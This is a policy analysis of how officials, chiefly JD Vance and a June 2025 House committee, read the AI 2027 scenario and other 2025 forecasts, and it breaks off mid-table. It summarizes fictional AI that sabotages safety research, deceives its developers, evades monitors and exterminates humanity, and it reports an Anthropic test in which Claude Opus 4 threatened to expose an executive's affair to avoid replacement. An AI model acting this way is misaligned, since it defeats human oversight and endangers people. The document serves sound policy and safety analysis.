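# How policymakers read AI 2027 and other 2025 scenarios of automated AI research

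## What the 2025 scenarios said, and how to tell what a reader took from them

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a forecast written as a month-by-month story and published online on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional American company whose AI systems take over its research. In one of the two endings, almost everyone dies. Its readers included people in the US government, but it is not obvious what they took from it, because the story contains two warnings that can support opposing policies. The loss-of-control warning is that any developer, including one on the reader's own side, could build AI that escapes human control. The competition warning is that whoever automates AI research first gains a decisive lead, so a rival must not be first.

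Automated AI research means AI systems designing, coding and testing new AI systems with less and less human supervision. Takeoff is the period in which such research speeds up AI progress, taking AI from human-level research ability to far beyond it. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals other than those its developers intended. Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best humans at every intellectual task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term officials often use loosely, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

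Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Romeo Dean was then a Harvard student, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable. The fifth author, Thomas Larsen, was already familiar with Washington policymaking. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described him as the former head of the Center for AI Policy, which advises policymakers of both parties.

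### The story up to the vote

OpenBrain, the fictional company, leads its competitors by three to nine months. In late 2025 it decides to concentrate on AI that is good at AI research. It expects that the more of its own research it can automate, the faster it can pull away from other American companies and from a Chinese rival, DeepCent. In early 2026, using a model named Agent-1 internally makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50 percent faster than they would without AI.

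AI 2027 expresses such gains as a research multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers all the work of finding better algorithms, including waiting for experiments to finish. It excludes the other main source of AI progress, buying more computing power, which continues at its usual pace.

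China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power and is roughly six months behind. In mid-2026 its leadership nationalizes AI research and starts gathering chips in a guarded zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, and its safety team finds that the model could probably hack into outside servers, copy itself and avoid detection if it escaped and tried to. A month later Chinese agents steal Agent-2's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. The US president responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage, and both countries reposition forces around Taiwan.

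Agent-3 follows in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. Research progress speeds up only fourfold, because programming was never the only constraint. By June, after more training, the speedup reaches tenfold, and most of the human staff can no longer contribute anything useful.

In August the White House grasps what is happening. Officials prepare to seize the data centers of lagging American companies if the lead shrinks, and ask the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese ones. A much smaller group works on what to do if an AI goes rogue. Chinese overtures about an arms-control treaty lead nowhere. Kokotajlo and colleagues put a number on each stage:

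| Date in the story | System | Research multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-1, latest version | 2 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 10 |
| August 2027 | OpenBrain's systems | 25 |
| August 2027 | DeepCent's systems | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

In AI 2027, Agent-4 makes a year of algorithmic progress every week, but it is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and, except on a narrow range of checkable questions, could not distinguish honest answers from ones that only looked honest. As a result, Agent-4 cares about succeeding at tasks and advancing AI research, and sees its developers' rules as a nuisance. It plans to build a successor loyal to itself.

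OpenBrain catches Agent-4, though only on circumstantial evidence. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, its performance on some safety research improves, as if the noise had disrupted subtle sabotage. Probes of its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover at odd moments. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, but the company's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a committee of officials and executives to oversee the company. The committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4 in one ending, and six to four against in the other.

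### The two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes to continue. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave the problem in place. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 around a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4, and Agent-5 wins officials' trust by advising them extremely well. In November 2027, with DeepCent three months behind, China's leader offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause, because he fears American power and his own safety researchers have frightened him. OpenBrain's leadership asks the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the race continues.

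DeepCent then produces its own misaligned superintelligence. The American and Chinese systems each urge their governments into an arms buildup, then broker a peace between them. The peace centers on Consensus-1, a jointly designed AI that is supposed to serve both nations but actually serves the two AIs. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 uses biological weapons to kill nearly all humans, in China as well as America, because they are in the way of its factories.

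In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain cuts the link through which Agent-4's copies share memory, brings in dozens of outside researchers, and questions the copies separately until their lies contradict one another. It then shuts Agent-4 down. The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read but is weaker, with a multiplier of 20 compared with the 70 Agent-4 had reached. By December, OpenBrain has lost its lead.

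The United States regains its lead by concentrating computing power in one company. The president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to move the chips of five other American companies to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's. China wants a mutual slowdown and considers war to get one, but the two governments reach no agreement. By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again, with a multiplier of 200 to DeepCent's 150, and the president chooses a "We win, they lose" strategy over a compromise.

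OpenBrain's next systems really are aligned, but DeepCent's are not, because Beijing, afraid of falling behind, settled for a safety method that took little time. DeepCent-2 secretly betrays its own government in a deal with the American superintelligence, Safer-4, in return for a share of the resources of space. The public sees the deal as a peace treaty. Around 2030, protests in China turn into a bloodless coup that the AIs have organized. Elections follow, and most of the world joins a federation that carries the United Nations name but is controlled by the United States.

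The "slowdown" ending of AI 2027 involves less restraint than its name suggests. OpenBrain spends a few months rebuilding its systems, then races again with most of the country's usable chips, and the United States wins. A reader who mainly wanted to beat China could find that ending encouraging. In the race ending, the United States has a three-month lead, but it doesn't save anyone.

### What the authors said they were doing

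Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote on the AI 2027 website that the scenario "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they aimed for predictive accuracy. They worked forward from the present one period at a time, then discarded the draft and started over, many times. This process produced the race ending. They added the slowdown branch afterward because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

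In an appendix to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues said they thought a vote to slow down was better than a vote to race, although they did not endorse many of the decisions in either branch. They also said the slowdown ending rested on optimistic technical assumptions. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, went further in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*. He considered the race ending the only realistic path and found the slowdown full of "wildly optimistic miracles." Kokotajlo and colleagues left their policy advice for later work, so an official who treated either ending of the 2025 story as their plan had misread it. That later work includes a 2026 sequel that calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, as Axios reported in *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

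Readers can also misread the date in the title. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in a November 2025 note that 2027 had been their modal, or single most likely, year for AGI when they published. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later because many things can cause delay. In a reply to critics, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* illustrates this with a 30 percent chance each of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest. None is likely enough to belong in a most-likely story. But if they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, so at least one delay is more likely than not.

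In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that AI 2027's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. The authors also thought it plausible that the crucial period in 2027 could run up to five times slower or faster than they depicted, and they kept revising their dates after publication. An official who dismisses the scenario because 2027 looks too early has rejected its dates, but may still accept everything it claims about what happens once AI can do the research.

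### Why one mechanism carries both warnings

Suppose that AI makes research ten times faster and that one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. That lead, which used to mean one product release, would now equal the progress human researchers make in 10 × 3 = 30 months. The competition message rests on this reasoning, and the AI Futures Project put it in almost those terms when a critic doubted that one company would dominate: "even a small calendar lead will translate into a big gap in capabilities."

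Suppose the leading company wants three months to examine a system that worries its staff, while its research continues. By the end of the review, the company has made 30 months of ordinary progress, and the system is long out of date. The story has a small version of this in April 2027, when humans need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one day. If the company pauses its research during the review and its rival does not, the company loses its whole lead. The committee in the story faces this choice. At Agent-4's multiplier of 50, DeepCent's two-month lag amounts to 100 months of ordinary algorithmic progress, or more than eight years.

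The example needs two corrections, both from the appendices to AI 2027. First, the multiplier covers only algorithms, and AI 2027 attributes about half of normal AI progress to algorithms and half to added computing power. A multiplier of 10 on one half and 1 on the other gives (10 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5.5, which AI 2027 rounds to about 5. The three-month lead is therefore worth about 15 months of overall AI progress, not 30. Second, the multiplier is a relative speed, and research runs into diminishing returns. If human researchers would have reached the limits of a line of work in five to ten years, AI with a multiplier of 100 would reach them in 18 to 37 days. After that, a lead stops growing and a rival can close it.

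The arithmetic does not show whether the leader controls the AI it has built. If it does, the extra months give its government an advantage, and it makes sense to worry about who is first. Otherwise the AI has the advantage, and being first determines only which laboratory the trouble starts in. Two people who accept every multiplier in the table above can still disagree completely about policy because they disagree about misalignment.

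### Other scenarios of 2025

Two other works from that year belong in the comparison, though neither is a second detailed scenario with known readers in government. Clymer (2025), in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, tells of an AI called U3 that reaches superintelligence, takes covert control of its developer's computers, spreads to rival nations, provokes a war between major powers with fabricated intelligence and releases engineered pathogens. The survivors end up in confinement. No US official or legislator appears to have named the story in public. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* for policymakers, but it argues for a strategy and has no plot. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt formerly ran Google and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They propose securing domestic supplies of chips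 and drones, keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors, and deterring rivals through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The host of the Lawfare podcast described this deterrence as great powers sabotaging one another's AI projects before they risk either domination by one state or a catastrophic loss of control, so a single policy addresses both dangers. The Center for AI Safety has promoted the paper with a supporter's appeal to policymakers to "put this strategy into action," but the appeal is not evidence that any policymaker read it.

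### Four readings, and what would show each

Some readers of *AI 2027* may take away only the warning about loss of control, that the technology is dangerous whoever builds it. Others may take away only the message about competition. They remember the theft of Agent-2 and the shrinking lead, and assume that an American AI would do as Americans told it.

A reader can also coherently accept both warnings. Such a reader might want a large lead so that the leader could give up some of it to work on safety, or might want a treaty because neither side can slow down alone. But people can also mix the two warnings without working out how they fit together. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and described the "rogue AI army" in it as a form of AGI. He then went straight from this image of losing control of AI to naming China as the adversary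 and discussing its push to dominate AGI (U.S. Congress, 2025).

The fourth possibility is that the reader rejects the premise, a position with serious defenders. According to the AI Futures Project, the technology writer Steve Newman pointed out that the forecast fits roughly a century of unaided research into about a year, which requires nearly every part of the work to speed up enormously. His argument draws on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering: if even 1 percent of a job cannot go faster, the whole job can never go more than 100 times faster. The project endorsed a reply by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that once AI outperforms the best human researchers at everything they do, no human task can slow it down, and the serious candidate for a bottleneck is the computing power that experiments need. Greenblatt thought much better judgment about which experiments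 to run might overcome even that. An official who rejects the premise need not know this debate, but should dispute either that AI will automate research or that progress will then accelerate.

| Reading | Words that would show it | Later action that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The official says that an American developer could lose control of its own AI | Tests, limits or a pause that bind American companies even where they cost speed |
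| Competition | The official cites the lead, the theft or China's program, and treats AI as obedient to its owner | Faster construction and fewer rules at home, with tighter controls on China |
| Both at once | The official states both dangers and says how one affects the other | Restraints at home together with measures to keep the lead or to bind China as well |
| Rejection of the premise | The official disputes automated research or the acceleration | Policy that treats AI as an ordinary technology |

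Some actions fit more than one row. Export controls on chips and better security for model weights help both a government that wants to win and one that wants room to slow down, and the United States also tightens its export controls in the slowdown ending. A measure that slows one's own side is much better evidence of what a reader took from a scenario, because someone who took away only the competition message would have no reason to adopt it.

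The best evidence that someone knows AI 2027 is an explicit mention of its title, an author's name or a detail that originated there, such as OpenBrain. General talk of superintelligence or a race with China is much weaker evidence, since both were common in Washington before the scenario was published in April 2025. The AI Futures Project counted almost a million visitors to its website in the first few weeks, but that doesn't show whether any particular official was one of them. Receiving a copy or attending a briefing is evidence of exposure. Even an explicit mention may reveal nothing about which warning the person took from it.

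Judging whether a scenario influenced a policymaker requires knowing what they thought before they read it. A legislator who called for beating China in 2023 and calls for it again after reading *AI 2027* has given no sign that the scenario influenced them. The same applies to politicians who warn about AI's dangers. Representative Brad Sherman held up the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a congressional hearing and recommended it, but he had warned in a 2007 speech that engineered intelligence might prove more explosive than the spread of nuclear weapons, so the book supported a view he already held. Evidence of influence has to include some change, such as a new concern, a reversal, or the person's own statement that the scenario changed their mind.

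What officials do later is the strongest evidence of what they took from a scenario, but it is also the hardest to trace to a cause. New models, accidents, lobbying and elections all came between the scenario's publication and anything officials did in 2026, and any of them could explain a change in policy. The case is strong when an official names the scenario, departs from an earlier position and then acts in line with the new one. Silence is little evidence either way, because officials have reasons not to cite a story in which AI exterminates humanity, and one who never mentions it may have read it closely. We can therefore conclude that someone rejected the premise only if they said they disagreed with it.

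## Vice President Vance's answer about pausing AI, May 2025

About seven weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, Vice President JD Vance said on a podcast that he had read it. He mentioned it in one sentence, without giving its title, in an interview of more than an hour. A moment later, the interviewer asked whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might continue. Admirers and critics of the scenario have since cited this answer to support opposite conclusions.

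Ross Douthat, who interviewed Vance, is a conservative columnist at the *New York Times* and, like Vance, a Catholic. They met at the US embassy in Rome the day after Pope Leo XIV's inaugural mass, just after Vance had seen the pope. *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025) is an hour long and is mostly about faith, immigration and trade. AI comes up near the end, and the part about Vance's worries lasts about four and a half minutes.

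### The exchange in order

Douthat brought up AI by way of Pope Leo XIV. The pope had taken his name from Leo XIII, who worked out a Catholic response to the industrial era, and had said he was thinking about AI in the same way. Douthat called Vance the administration's point person on AI and asked how likely he thought an AI-driven economic revolution was during Trump's term. He mentioned that his last guest (Kokotajlo) had prophesied "imminent AI-driven doom." But before Vance had said anything about AI, Douthat steered him away from the main danger in AI 2027 by asking about the downsides "not even on the apocalyptic scale, but on the cultural scale," such as how people would respond to a sense of their own obsolescence.

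Vance was optimistic about jobs. He said new technology more often makes workers productive than replaces them, and he gave the example of bank tellers. In the 1970s people predicted that the job would disappear, but by his account the country now has more tellers than when the cash machine arrived, doing slightly different work. Douthat pointed out that this implied slow change compared with current predictions. Vance agreed that he expected "a relatively slow pace of change." He thought truck drivers might sleep more, do more of the last miles of delivery and earn higher wages.

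Vance's expectation of slow change is hard to reconcile with AI 2027, which warns of a runaway system and of a rival suddenly taking the lead. Both warnings depend on AI making years of progress in months, so someone who expects slow change has little reason to fear either. But Vance was talking about the labor market, and someone could expect trucking to change slowly while AI research advances quickly. He did not say whether he expected AI to automate research, so he did not reject the scenario's premise.

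Vance said he worried about nearly all of AI's effects outside the economy. He began with dating, which he had discussed with the pope that day. He said young men and women were not pairing off, and he thought dating apps were partly to blame and AI could make the isolation worse. He pictured millions of American teenagers talking to chatbots that did not serve their interests, or that gave them such a steady dopamine rush that people with their own wants and needs would seem disappointing. In *AI #117*, published in the newsletter thezvi, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz mocked the idea that self-driving trucks would leave the number of drivers unchanged, but thought Vance had begun to express his actual opinions when he discussed chatbots.

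Vance then turned to defense and technology. He warned that Americans could soon wake up to find that cybersecurity no longer existed and that a safe bank account was "a relic of the past." He added that AI could make strange things happen in space and leave communications systems hostile or useless. "So, yeah, I'm worried about this stuff," he said, then told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He had not listened to the podcast episode, but Douthat said that if he had read the paper he had the gist, and moved to his next question.

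The remark almost certainly refers to AI 2027, so it is good evidence that Vance had read the scenario, or at least said he had. It is much weaker evidence of what he took from it. He seems to have connected it with the dangers he had just listed. The scenario does include hacking, but it is not about lonely teenagers or failing satellites. Vance mentioned no character, event or argument from it, and Douthat did not ask for one.

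Douthat's last question on AI was whether the US government was capable of taking a pause. He asked about a case in which AI "seems to be getting out of control in some way," which he distinguished from "the ultimate Skynet scenario," a reference to the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He suggested that a pause would be difficult "for the reasons you've described, the arms race component." But Vance had not described an arms race or mentioned China in the published discussion of AI.

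Vance called the question a good one and said he did not know the answer. Repeating Douthat's phrase "arms race component," he asked what would happen if America paused and China did not. He said Americans might end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Douthat had asked what the government was able to do, and Vance answered that question without saying whether a pause would be wise or what would justify one. He did not dispute that AI could get out of control, but the danger he described was that Americans would live under an AI that serves China. This happens in neither ending of AI 2027, because Beijing loses control of its own AI in both. A reader whose main lesson from AI 2027 was the risk of losing control could have replied that an AI nobody controls would be no use to China either.

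Without waiting for another question, Vance returned to the pope. He said that one of the most profound things Leo could do for the world was to guide people through the changes AI would bring. He added that the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership, at least full-scale moral leadership," but that the church was. This moved the conversation away from the decision Douthat had asked about. A pope cannot order an American company to stop training a model, or check whether a Chinese company has stopped. Vance had also said earlier in the interview that he makes his own practical judgments, informed by the church, and does not simply do what the pope tells him, so his appeal to Leo did not commit the administration to anything.

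### What he had said in Paris

Vance had set out his earlier position in February 2025, two months before AI 2027 came out. In *Remarks*, a speech at an international AI summit in Paris, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that conferences on new technology were often too risk-averse, and that no breakthrough had ever called so clearly for the opposite attitude. He promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard," that the administration would resist excessive regulation and keep AI free of ideological bias, and that workers would benefit. He compared AI to the steam engine and Bessemer steel, which places it among the great industrial technologies but still treats it as a familiar kind of technology.

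In the speech's best-known line, Vance said the AI future is "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," but by building power plants and chip factories. He argued that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, politicians should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. Near the end, he acknowledged that not all safety concerns "go out the window." However, he refused to sign the summit's final statement (Deseret News, 2025).

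Two other passages are more relevant to what he said in Rome. In one, Vance warned other countries against cheap technology from authoritarian regimes, such as surveillance cameras and 5G equipment. He said that partnering with such regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master." He did not name China, but almost everyone in the audience must have understood that he meant it. In May he used almost the same image of servitude to a foreign power's technology. He cannot have got the image from AI 2027, which only a small group had read in February.

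In the other passage, Vance described holding a saber the day before that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but tools of liberty in the right ones. He argued that if the countries at the summit chose to hold themselves back on AI, they would put at risk the project that Lafayette and the American founders had begun. The comparison depends on AI doing what its user wants, as a saber does, and the loss-of-control warning is that it may not.

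| Subject | Paris, February 2025 | Rome, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | AI "will never replace human beings" | AI will mostly make workers more productive |
| Dangers | Censorship, biased systems, misuse by hostile governments | Isolated teenagers, the end of cybersecurity, disrupted communications |
| China | Unnamed authoritarian regimes could become a country's "master" | Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI |
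| Holding back | It would endanger the American project | The government may be unable to, because China might continue |
| AI out of control | Vance does not raise it | Douthat raises it, and Vance neither accepts nor disputes it |

Vance said much the same about jobs and China on both occasions. The second time, however, he volunteered a list of dangers and did not argue when someone suggested a pause. AI 2027 could have contributed to both changes, most plausibly to his worry about cybersecurity.

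The occasions also differed. In Paris, Vance was speaking for the administration to governments that he suspected of planning to regulate American companies. In Rome, he was talking to a fellow Catholic on a day when he had met a pope with a known interest in AI, and Douthat had asked him specifically about his worries. The Paris speech was a prepared address, and nobody asked him during it what he would do if AI seemed to be slipping out of control. If someone had, he might have said "I don't know" then too. Vance did not say that AI 2027 had changed his mind about anything, so the case that it influenced him remains weak.

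### The dispute over the answer

SE Gyges, a critic of AI 2027, argued in a debate on the forum LessWrong that the interview showed the scenario had failed. Gyges said that if AI 2027 was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously, it had done the opposite, because Vance treated a pause as something that might harm America in a race with China. Gyges thought most readers took the story this way, whatever its authors intended, and blamed the writing. One author had rewritten the text to be entertaining, and Gyges thought the thriller about China drew attention away from the material on safety.

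Gyges also objected to the plot, in which the Chinese AI is always misaligned and only the American one has a chance of being aligned, so worrying about safety amounts to wanting America to win. Gyges thought that policymakers who have to choose between pausing and beating China will always reject the pause, and that anyone who wanted to turn them against regulation would present the choice in exactly this way.

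A LessWrong commenter found this uncharitable. The commenter argued that Washington had been preoccupied with China for more than a decade, and that its default response to any new technology was that America must stay ahead. Officials usually thought of AI much as they thought of drones, so the commenter considered it a remarkable success for a single piece of writing that a vice president had spoken of a pause as a conceivable option. The commenter also thought Vance's worry about whether China would pause too was reasonable, and took his answer as a sign that he had some real understanding of how people could lose control of AI.

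The commenter is right that Washington already saw AI as a race. In January 2025, the day after he attended Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War." According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Wang and other technology executives had been making that argument for years. Vance's own Paris speech is further evidence that he did not get the idea from AI 2027. Gyges could still argue that the story strengthened a belief it should have weakened, but we can't test that from the interview, because Douthat brought up the arms race before Vance did. Given the Paris speech, it seems likely that Vance would have thought of China anyway, but we can't tell from the transcript.

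Gyges also overstated the result, because Vance did not reject a pause. He said he did not know whether the government could manage one, and the reason he gave would no longer apply if China paused too. This was far from an endorsement, but a flat refusal would have been easy and consistent with everything he had said in Paris.

The commenter's reading also fits the transcript imperfectly. Douthat introduced the idea of a pause, so Vance deserves credit only for not dismissing it. Nothing Vance said shows that he understood the loss-of-control warning. He did not describe an AI with goals of its own or suggest that an American company might build one. In a friendly interview, calling something a good question and admitting uncertainty is an easy way to get past a difficult subject.

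Another participant in the debate pointed out that China does not pause in either ending of AI 2027. In the slowdown ending, the United States slows down alone and still regains its lead, which is one answer to the question that troubled Vance. Mowshowitz also noticed this, and suggested that the United States might get into a strong enough position to pause, as it does in the story. Vance had read the scenario, which deals with the exact problem Douthat put to him, but he did not mention this possibility, and nothing else in his answer recognizably drew on the story. He may have forgotten the slowdown ending, never reached it, or found it implausible, which would be a fair judgment given its optimistic assumptions.

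Mowshowitz was more hopeful than Gyges. He treated the answer as an "opening bid", meaning that Vance would pause if it was necessary and China did the same. This is a natural inference, since Vance objected only to pausing alone. But Vance neither said he would accept a joint pause nor suggested asking China for one.

Vance cited no warnings from the paper, although Wikipedia states that he cited its warnings on international coordination. He mentioned the paper while talking about hacking and space, before the question of a pause had come up. His remark about China was a reply to Douthat, and he did not credit it to the paper. At the end he asked for moral leadership from the church, and he said nothing about agreements between governments. The Wikipedia statement appears to combine these separate remarks into a single endorsement.

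Vance's answer best fits a reading of AI 2027 as a message about competition. He named China's possible refusal to stop as the obstacle to a pause, and he feared an AI controlled by China. But he held that view before he read the scenario, so the interview is better evidence that AI 2027 didn't change his mind than that he learned anything from it.

### Vance on AI in 2026

Vance did sound more worried about AI the following spring. The main cause was Mythos, a new model from Anthropic, which gave him a more immediate reason for concern than a fictional scenario. In April 2026, after a White House briefing on what the newest models could do, he held a call with the heads of the leading AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX. "We all need to work together on this," he told them, according to people familiar with the matter. The administration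 as a whole was also moving away from its hands-off approach, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes.

NBC News reported in May 2026 that Vance still largely supported the advance of AI and remained wary of regulation, but that he had grown more skeptical in public as polls found voters concerned. For example, he had stressed that new models must protect businesses and consumers from weaknesses in cybersecurity. He had raised the same danger in Rome just before he mentioned AI 2027, so this concern is the best candidate for a lasting effect of the paper, though not a strong one. Mythos and the polls came much closer in time to the change than his reading of the scenario a year earlier, and a politician could worry about the security of bank accounts without having read it.

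Pope Leo did roughly what Vance had hoped for by addressing AI in his first encyclical, a formal letter on church teaching. *Pope Leo warns AI should be disarmed in manifesto on potential dangers* (Merchant, Rennan and Nawaz) reports that Leo wanted AI to be "disarmed" and urged major regulation against risks that included war and economic dislocation. Political Wire's *Vance Calls Pope Leo's AI Warnings Profound* (2026) reports that Vance said what he had read of the text sounded "very profound" and was what one would hope for from a leader of the church. He added that moral principles never change but that people must apply them differently as the world changes.

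That last remark left Vance free to admire the principle of disarming without applying it until China did. A call to disarm has the same problem as a pause, since a government that fears China will want to know whether China is disarming too.

He also told NBC News that "if we make it through this successfully," the moral leadership of the pope and the church would be a large part of the reason. With that "if," he conceded that people might not make it through, which is much further than he went in Paris. But he did not say what failure would consist of, and the encyclical he was praising covered several dangers. The dangers Vance had spelled out himself, in Rome and since, were the harm chatbots do to the young, attacks on computer systems and domination by China. These involve companies hooking their users or people turning AI against others. He had not included an American developer losing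 control of its own system.

Vance returned to Douthat's podcast around the middle of 2026. In *JD Vance on the Morality of the Trump Administration*, Douthat asked him about a peace deal with Iran, his book on returning to Christianity and his differences with the pope over the war. Neither man brought up AI, but Douthat chose the topics and was short of time, so the omission is weak evidence about Vance's interest in the subject.

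In the second interview, Douthat suggested that Vance had privately opposed the war he was now defending. Vance did not confirm this, but said that he gives the president his honest opinion and then supports whatever the president decides. He asked whether it would be appropriate for a vice president to "whine publicly" about a decision he disliked. If he follows the same rule on AI, his public statements are a poor guide to his own views wherever the president has settled the policy. The Paris speech presented the administration's position as much as his own. His "I don't know" in Rome reveals a little more about what he thinks, because it was not the administration's position.

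Vance also defended making a deal with a government he did not trust. "People break contracts," he said of the Iranians, and a big part of the agreement was checking that they honored their side before they received any economic benefit. He did not connect this to AI, and inspectors know much more about counting uranium than about finding a hidden training run. But verification is meant to address the objection he raised in Rome, that China might not pause when America did, and he did not treat Iran's likely bad faith as a reason to refuse an agreement.

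## The House hearing on AI and China, June 2025

On June 25, 2025, about five weeks after Vance's interview, the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) held a hearing on AI and China that lasted an hour and forty minutes. The official transcript, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), doesn't mention AI 2027, its authors or any of its characters, and the witnesses' written statements don't mention the scenario either. The hearing is good evidence of what legislators were thinking nearly three months after the scenario came out, but it doesn't show that any of them had read it.

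Members named other things they had read. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, cited a newsletter by one of the witnesses. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said he had studied the work of an economist at MIT. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, described an experiment that the AI company Anthropic had released the week before. Their silence about AI 2027 is therefore slightly stronger evidence than usual, though still weak, that they were not thinking about it.

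### The three witnesses

Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense research institute, saw a single race for technical dominance. Mahnken (2025), in *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, named two ways the United States could lose. It could "take counsel of our fears" and slow down until China overtook it, or carelessly let China keep taking American innovations and data. He wanted the government to protect data better and create strong demand for AI in areas vital to security and the economy. He called AI's development difficult or even impossible to predict. He didn't reject the idea of a takeoff, but gave no sign of planning for one.

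Mahnken described China as a fast follower that takes in other countries' inventions and improves on them. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on the hearing, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that this undercuts the case for simply going faster. If China follows whatever America does, faster American progress also speeds up China, and policymakers should ask what helps China follow. In AI 2027, the theft of Agent-2 has this effect, as OpenBrain's research speeds up its rival.

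Mahnken also worried about people trusting AI too much, but he expected the Chinese to make that mistake. He said China's military treats war as a science with correct answers, so its commanders might let algorithms decide and blunder into a war they could not win. He said Americans put human judgment at the center. In AI 2027, by contrast, American officials come to trust Agent-5 because its advice is so good.

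Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told the committee that the United States was in two races with China. The first is a long-familiar kind of competition for commercial, military and diplomatic advantage, in which AI is a new tool. The second is a race toward superintelligence, which Beall described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such systems. He said the world could face a crisis if any nation, especially a hostile one, built superintelligence today.

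Beall proposed different policies for the two races. To win the ordinary one, he wanted deregulation, faster construction and a military "twice as lethal at half the cost." To prepare for superintelligence, he asked Congress for a classified program to measure the risk of losing control, and for a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. But the same companies compete in both races using the same chips, so the faster construction and fewer rules that would help America compete would also bring superintelligence closer. Beall did not explain how to speed up one race without speeding up the other.

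Beall's written statement made a stronger case for restraint than his spoken one. Beall (2025) wrote that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that the United States and China might need a treaty. In his spoken testimony, he left out both points and promised the committee measures "to assure American victory." But he also told members plainly that people might lose control of advanced AI, which he had not put in those words in writing.

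Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that America had to both win and get safety right. Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, predicted that companies could build "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data center, by late 2026 or early 2027. The date is close to the one in AI 2027, but he offered it as his own view and Anthropic's expectation.

Clark's example of an accident came from a test by his own company, Anthropic. Its model Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional firm, where emails implied that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to expose the affair. Clark said that other companies' models behaved similarly, that the setup was extreme, and that nobody had seen this behavior in real use. He concluded, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage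 this in China."

This turned a story about American AI misbehaving into a reason for America to lead. Clark was right that a company that publishes its tests gives outsiders a chance to notice a problem, but noticing a problem does not fix it. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team also catches its AI misbehaving, but in one ending the oversight committee keeps using it because China is close behind.

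Clark also submitted results from a test in which Anthropic asked several AI models to speed up the training of another model. The median speedup was 0.4 percent for the original R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and 8.5 percent for an updated version, compared with 200 percent for Claude Opus 4 and 400 percent for an experienced human engineer. The research multiplier in AI 2027 covers much more than this one engineering task. But the figures were directly relevant to which country was closer to automating research, and no member asked about them.

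### How the members divided

Sixteen members attended and fourteen spoke. The table groups the speakers by the danger each one emphasized, using the same four readings as for AI 2027, with an extra row for those who mainly asked about something else.

| Reading | Members | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Tokuda | 1 |
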